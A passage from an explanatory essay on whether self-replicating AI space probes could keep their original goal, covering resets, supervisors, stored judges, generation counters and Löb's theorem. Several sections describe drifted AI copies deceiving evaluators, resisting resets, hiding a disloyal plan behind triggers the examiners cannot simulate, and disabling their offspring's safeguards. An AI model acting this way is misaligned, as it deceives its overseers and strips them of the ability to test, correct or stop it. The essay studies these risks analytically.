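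Hendrycks and Harris also differ on where the variation comes from. Blind evolution, as in animals, needs copying errors. If errors are too rare, there is nothing new to select, and a probe with nine duplicates of each bit would have almost no errors. Selection could still act on differences that already exist. If half the probes double every generation and half triple, the average growth factor rises from 2.5 to 2.6 in one generation without any error. If errors are common, the fastest-growing design may lose to a slower one that tolerates mistakes better. Harris notes that this has happened in experiments with viruses.

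In Harris's own model, variation comes from deliberate design changes, which the copying machinery would preserve. A lineage could therefore change completely without any copying errors. Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on who chooses the survivors, whatever the error rate.

An AI that designs its successors must also judge them, and Harris warns that it can be fooled. If an AI gains resources both by being capable and by deceiving its evaluators, selection will favour both traits. A parent probe that chose which offspring to launch by questioning them would favour those that were good at giving the right answers. Harris suggests using objective tests instead, such as performance on a well-defined task. But a copy that wanted only to grow could also pass a mapping test if passing got it launched.

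In Harris's model, AIs don't communicate or adapt to one another's behaviour, but both would matter among probes at neighbouring stars. The model also assumes that humans control the computing power. At a distant star, nobody from home can decide which copies get resources, so only the copies themselves can. A parent can scrap offspring whose goals differ from its own, which removes drifted copies if the parent still wants to map planets, but faithful ones if the parent has drifted.

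## Could copies learn and improve without losing the original goal?

An originator could try to prevent value drift by sending out copies that can't learn. *To evolve or not to evolve* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) includes this among its safeguards for self-replicating machines on the Moon, whose neural networks would have fixed weights. A mapping probe built this way would keep whatever goal its weights contained, but it would also keep repeating its mistakes, such as loading its furnaces with an unfamiliar ore that clogs them. Fixed weights alone might not preserve its behaviour, because a few remembered conversations can change what a model does. The originator would therefore have to restrict the copy's memory as well.

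A copy that can learn may solve the furnace problem in a year, but after a century of improving furnaces, it may care more about metal than about planets. Forethought proposes several ways to get the benefits of learning without this drift. Its proposals are mostly meant for an institution run by AIs on one planet, where the members can consult one another in less than a second. A probe may be 4.2 light-years from its nearest neighbour, though it can run several copies of its AI on board.

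### Going back to a tested state

The simplest remedy is to regularly reset a copy to an earlier state that its makers have tested thoroughly. The probe can carry that state as a file, so distance doesn't prevent the reset.

Suppose a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of drifting in any year. Over 10,000 years without resets, it would stay faithful for about 1,000 years on average and spend the other 9,000 pursuing something else. With a reset every January, it would drift about ten times, for an average of six months each time, so it would lose about five years. This assumes that a drifted copy doesn't stop the next reset. It would have good reason to stop it, so the originator would want a simple device outside the AI's control to carry out the resets.

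A copy that is reset every January forgets what it learned, so it can't complete a ten-year study. Forethought would use frequent resets only for tasks that need little background. The probe could keep its map and its measurements, but keeping its lessons is riskier. In the experiments on AI memory, a note that a user disliked being asked for confirmation was enough to make a fresh session behave unsafely. But if the probe discards all its lessons, it has to rediscover the problem with the ore every year.

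### Supervisors who know less

For longer tasks, Forethought suggests that less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. One copy might spend thirty years learning to refine the strange ore. A second, started recently from the original file, would read only the finished designs and have to approve each one before the factory built it. The supervisor could recognise a plan to dismantle a planet even if it didn't understand the chemistry.

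Both copies run on the same probe, so they don't have to wait for signals. The arrangement takes extra computing, adds delay and loses good ideas that the supervisor can't follow. The supervisor could learn more to judge better, but that would expose it to whatever might have changed the researcher.

Tools that reveal what a neural network is computing might help with this. A supervisor could monitor the part of the researcher's network that represents its goal, and notice a change without hearing the argument that caused it. Such tools can explain only small parts of today's networks, but Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eventually develop highly transparent AI if it chose its designs partly for transparency and was willing to pay for the analysis.

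### A judge in storage

Some decisions will be too unfamiliar for the supervisor to judge. For these, Forethought suggests storing the goal as a mind that understands what the goal was for. This could be an AI, or a detailed simulation of a human brain if anyone learns to make one. Before launch, the originator could spend years discussing borderline cases with it. When a hard case came up, the probe would start the stored mind, explain the situation, ask for a ruling and shut it down again.

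The judge hasn't done any work at the star, so that work can't have made it drift. But it has to learn enough to rule on the case, which could be a lot after 10,000 years, and whoever summarizes the evidence can influence the ruling. Forethought would therefore start several copies of the judge and give them the evidence in different orders. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all of them could then compare conclusions.

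Ten pieces of evidence can be presented in about 3.6 million orders, so the probe could try only a sample. If the judges still disagreed after discussing the case, the probe could choose an option that was probably not the best but couldn't do serious harm, such as leaving a disputed planet alone.

For a complicated goal, Forethought would prefer that an institution have a central authority decide what the goal means. The institution could then devote substantial resources to getting each interpretation right, and everyone would follow the same one. Its other AIs would only have to share the authority's aims and ask it when they were unsure. But most copies would be too far from the originator to wait for an answer.

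Each probe would therefore need its own judges. They would start out identical but hear different cases, and their rulings could gradually make the goal mean different things at different stars. Neighbouring probes could reduce this divergence by exchanging rulings and agreeing on common ones when the matter wasn't urgent. Ellery and Eiben's safeguards would prevent such exchanges, because they also include removing the machines' ability to message one another.

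### When lineages meet again

Two lineages that have had no contact for 50,000 years might meet at a star that both want to map. They might have the same goal but pursue it differently. Forethought suggests that they could settle such differences using rules that the originator fixed in advance and both lineages preserved exactly.

For example, one lineage might count two planets that orbit each other as two, while the other counts them as one. The rule might require them to start the stored judge, present their cases and accept its ruling. The lineages could compare checksums to confirm that their copies of the judge were identical.

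This could work well for honest disagreements, but a drifted lineage would obey the rule only if it expected a favorable ruling or feared a fight. The originator can't foresee every dispute, so a narrow rule such as "the first to arrive keeps the star" covers few cases, though it is easy to apply. "Ask the judge" covers many more but gives each side a reason to mislead the judge.

Forethought also mentions a more cautious plan for a civilisation that wants only to outlive its planet. The civilisation could settle a few neighbouring systems, close enough to communicate with a delay of a few years. With this plan, an originator that wanted to map the galaxy would have to leave nearly all of it unmapped.

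### A limit on generations

The originator could also limit how many generations can inherit a mistake. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, looks at how cells limit the number of times they divide. Their chromosomes end in protective caps called telomeres, which in humans lose 50 to 200 of DNA's chemical letters with each division. When the telomeres become too short, the cell stops dividing. Similarly, a probe could give each copy, before launch, a counter set one lower than its own, and a probe with a counter at zero would not replicate.

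Ellery finds that counters of this kind are vulnerable to something like cancer. The cells that produce eggs and sperm have an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres, and cancer cells use the same enzyme to keep dividing. Similarly, a drifted probe could set its offspring's counters to any number, because it builds them. The limit would therefore stop a lineage that had developed an odd definition of a planet but still followed its counters, though not one that reset them to keep spreading.

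Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations, so the originator could set the generation limit very low. But each probe in that plan launches a huge number of others, and a drifted probe in the first generation could do the same. Limiting how many probes each one can build would contain it better. If each probe could build only two others and the counter allowed three more generations, a drifted probe would have at most 14 descendants. These limits would also prevent the faithful probes from reaching most of the galaxy.

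On the Moon, people could stop the machines by withholding an essential material. Ellery notes that this wouldn't work on an interstellar probe, which finds its own supplies.

### Upgrading the copies

Resets and judges keep the original mind available, but a copy might need to improve on it. Forethought suggests looking for the smallest change that would give a trusted AI a new skill. Other copies would then test the changed version in simulations, especially of crises where disloyalty would do the most harm.

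An AI with greater general intelligence is harder to test because it may work out what its examiners are looking for. Forethought suggests making each version only slightly more capable than the last, so that several older copies with more computing power can check its decisions together.

A probe can do all of this without help from home. The originator could also send upgrades by radio, but each upgrade would reach the copies at different times, so copies at different stars would be running different versions. A copy would also have to consider whether the originator had drifted before sending the upgrade.

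Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that testing will never be enough. If each self-modification has an independent 1 in a million chance of going wrong, an AI that makes a billion of them has about a 1 in 10⁴³⁴ chance of getting them all right. Yudkowsky concludes that the AI should prove each change correct before making it.

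The chance of keeping the original goal depends on the number of upgrades and whether the risk stays the same each time. If each upgrade had a one-in-a-million risk of changing the goal, a lineage that upgraded itself once in each of 3,250 generations would have a 99.7% chance of keeping it throughout. If each version was also better at checking its successor, so that the risk halved every time, the total risk would never exceed 2 in a million. Nobody knows whether checking would improve that quickly, since the successors would also become more complicated.

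### Why is it hard to prove that a copy is safe?

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* is about how an agent that builds similar or slightly better versions of itself can trust them to keep similar goals. Researchers say such an agent "tiles", because the same pattern repeats from one version to the next. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that relies on proof has trouble trusting its successor, even if the successor is an exact copy.

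Suppose a parent probe acts only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system, T, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. Its next task is to build an offspring that also acts only after proving in T that the action is safe.

1. The offspring will fire its engines only if it finds a proof in T that firing them is safe.
2. The parent can't check all the offspring's decisions in advance, because they depend on what the offspring finds at its star. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the offspring does will be safe.
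3. To get this guarantee, the parent has to establish that if T proves an action safe, the action really is safe.
4. The parent also reasons in T, so T would have to vouch for its own proofs.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that a consistent system can't do this in general. His theorem applies to any system that can express ordinary arithmetic. For any statement φ:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

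So the parent cannot show that a proof of "firing the engines is safe" would be trustworthy unless it can already prove that firing them is safe, which is the work it wanted to leave to the offspring.

The reason involves a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if T proves S, then 1 = 2", and suppose that, for every sentence X, T proves "if T proves X, then X".

1. If T proved S, it could also verify that it had done so. Together, these two facts would give it a proof that 1 = 2.
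2. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves S, then T proves 1 = 2".
3. Since T vouches for its own proofs, it can go a step further and prove "if T proves S, then 1 = 2".
4. But that sentence is S. T has now proved S, so by the first step it also proves that 1 = 2.

A system that vouched for all its own proofs would therefore prove falsehoods.

A checksum can show that the offspring has the same program as its parent, but not that the offspring's proofs are trustworthy, because the parent can't show that even for its own proofs. If the parent refused to build a copy for this reason, it should also refuse to trust its own future decisions, which raise the same problem.

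The parent could add an axiom to T stating that everything T proves is true. It could then trust an offspring that used T alone, but each generation would need a weaker system than the one before. An originator that planned 3,250 generations could start with 3,250 of these axioms, and each generation would give one up. The last generation would have none and couldn't approve any offspring. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted lineages that could continue indefinitely and improve. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle in simplified settings, but thought these only partly solved the underlying problem.

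### Trust without certainty

An agent that reasons with probabilities doesn't need a guarantee. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to such an agent. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where they define an agent as trusting its successor, or its own later self, if it wouldn't prefer to modify it when given the chance.

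Demski and colleagues study agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew its situation. In the simplest case, the agent chooses one complete plan in advance, with a response to everything it might observe. They prove that this agent never gains by modifying itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks, because the plan could already have included any behaviour that self-modification would produce.

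But a complete plan leaves nothing for a successor to decide, and an originator sends intelligent copies because it can't plan for everything. Another theorem by Demski and colleagues covers an agent that makes each decision when the situation arises. The agent knows what method its later self will use but not what it will choose. This result needs stronger assumptions, including that each self-modification can change only one response and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be. They compare this knowledge to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

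Another difficulty is that standard probability theory assumes an agent already knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner without this ability, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved and improves them as it thinks longer. The paper treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and requires that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a reasoner can learn to trust its own future beliefs without first proving that they will be correct.

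Demski and colleagues think this is a good starting point for more realistic theorems. But the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the framework doesn't yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. The researchers expect even their next results to be "woefully unrealistic".

### Do real systems have this problem?

According to *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), current language models routinely revise their own outputs, train on data they generated and rewrite the software that turns them into agents. Some AI systems also discover algorithms that their developers use to build further AI. Developers usually keep such changes based on good test results rather than proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent them.

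To prove that a copy would keep its original goal, a developer would first have to define exactly what keeping it means. Nobody knows how to state mathematically what it means for a network of a trillion weights to "still want planets mapped". Tomasik suspects that this problem is fundamental, and that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove anything about it.

An originator might get around this by dividing its AI in two. A small program could control resets and launches, and the originator might be able to prove that this program never releases an offspring without the original file. The large network that does the learning would have no such proof. The proof would also cover only the program as written, not what happens if someone rebuilds the computer it runs on.

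### Who corrects the corrector?

If a supervisor checks the researcher, something has to check the supervisor, and so on. For random faults, the copies can avoid this endless chain by checking one another in a circle. Von Neumann's unreliable parts could limit one another's errors as long as they failed rarely and independently, and the same applies to judges. If each of five judges has an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding the goal, the chance that a majority gets it wrong is about 1 in 100,000.

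Some people debating self-maintaining AI online point out that when a copy learns something new, there is no stored original to check that knowledge against. Whatever checks it has to understand it, and so has to learn too. Others suggest a fixed core that holds the goal and directs the parts that learn. The first group doubts that a fixed core could predict what those parts would do in a complicated world. The core's task would be easier if it only had to veto a short list of dangerous actions, but then it would miss any drift that didn't involve one of them.

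Comparing copies also can't reveal a flaw they all share. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all five judges would accept the same bad argument, such as the claim that simulated planets are as good as real ones. The chance of a wrong ruling is then about 1 in 1,000, and adding more judges hardly lowers it.

To guard against a shared mistake, the originator could include judges of different designs, which might not all accept the same argument. But it would lose some of the advantages of exact copying, because it would have to put its goal into each design separately, and each version could contain a different small error.

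### A disloyal copy that passes the tests

A drifted copy has a reason to act like a faithful one during a test. Forethought thinks examiners as capable as the copy would have an advantage, because they could find and remove any clue that it was being tested. They could also run the same copy thousands of times, in different conversations and under different kinds of stress, while watching its internal activity for signs of dishonesty.

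But the examiners can't create some situations. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out which primes produced a given product can be practically impossible. A disloyal copy could behave well until someone showed it the two prime factors of a particular huge number. It could check them instantly by multiplying, but the examiners couldn't find them to include in a test. A probe could also use a simpler signal, such as time. It could behave well until it had observed its star for 500 years, a period that would take a great deal of computing to simulate realistically.

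Forethought proposes supervising the copy closely whenever it meets something unlike its tests, or looking for the hidden plan inside its network. A probe would often need this supervision, because nearly everything at a new star is unlike the tests.

A drifted copy has its best opportunity to escape the safeguards when it replicates, because it builds the offspring's judges, supervisors and reset device and could alter them or leave them out. The safeguards therefore have to catch a drifted parent before it launches anything. For example, the factory could require several freshly started copies to approve every launch. This would work only if the parent hadn't already gained control of the factory.

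### Would a goal eventually become permanent?

Tomasik gives a reason to expect that goals will eventually stop drifting. He compares a civilisation's values to a golf ball rolling around at random. The ball may roll for a long time, but if it falls into a hole, it stays there until something knocks it out. Similarly, a civilisation that learns to preserve its goals will keep them indefinitely unless a powerful outside force intervenes. AIs should find this easier than humans do because they can copy themselves exactly and return to earlier states.

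However, he doubts they will manage it. A future AI might be a society of many parts, like an economy or a human brain, with no single goal written anywhere. Its overall aims would shift as the balance between the parts changed. Drift could also be faster because software is easy to edit, and an AI could alter its goals far more quickly than evolution altered human brains. If several AIs were competing, each might have to improve itself too quickly to check its goals carefully. Tomasik also quotes Hanson, who thinks AIs might protect their values by storing them in small, separate modules with backups, but expects competition to change the values anyway.

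Tomasik leans towards thinking goal preservation is "pretty hard". Forethought is more optimistic, and thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to. But Forethought is less certain about this than about error correction, and admits that it can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

Some of Tomasik's doubts apply less to an originator than to a whole civilisation. An originator can choose a design with a clearly stated goal and, if it has no rivals, take its time over upgrades. But the golf ball analogy is less reassuring for an originator, because the course has many holes, each representing a different stable goal. A copy that drifts from the original goal may settle permanently on another. If it comes to want only growth, for example, it will protect that goal with the same resets and judges.

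### The price of permanence

Safeguards that work also preserve the originator's mistakes. Suppose the originator wants a core sample from every planet and never considered that one might have life. A copy then finds an ocean full of it. If the stored judges decide the originator would have wanted to protect that life, the copy can change its methods without drifting. But if the originator wouldn't have cared, faithful copies will drill through every living ocean they find. A copy that came to object would have drifted, and its supervisors would reset it.

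An institution that feared drift enough might go further and avoid any argument that had ever changed a copy's mind. Forethought describes simple AIs that would recognise such arguments and keep them from the others. In the extreme, the institution could stop all philosophical inquiry. A goal that the copies would abandon on reflection could then last indefinitely, because none of them would reflect on it. Forethought also says that minds that kept reflecting might all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever goals they started with. If so, an originator with an unusual goal could preserve it only by limiting what its copies thought about.

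Forethought thinks it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few routes it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. An originator could allow its copies to amend the goal after a long debate among their judges. But a drifted copy could try to use the same procedure, and any general vote would be slow. If copies across the whole galaxy sent their votes to its centre, the votes would take up to 50,000 years to arrive, and the result would take as long to get back.

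An institution on Earth could also make its values permanent gradually. It might begin with arrangements meant to last a few decades and extend them as it became surer of what it wanted. An originator has less opportunity to do this, because a probe leaves with whatever the originator believes at launch. Copies that accepted later corrections from home would solve this problem, but they would also accept corrections from an originator whose own values had drifted.

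The safeguards might also harm the copies. Forethought notes that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. If 10¹¹ probes each reset one AI every year for 100,000 years, there would be 10¹⁶ resets. Each might be like forgetting a year, or like dying and being replaced by an earlier version of oneself. The loyalty tests could be worse, because a copy in a simulated disaster might believe the disaster was real.

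Forethought thinks we may be able to design minds that such treatment wouldn't harm, but nobody knows how to check whether a design has succeeded. Among Hao and Ho's models, those that identified with their goal nearly always approved their own shutdown if an identical copy would take over. But they learned that approval in training, and a mind that has learned to accept a harm may still suffer from it.
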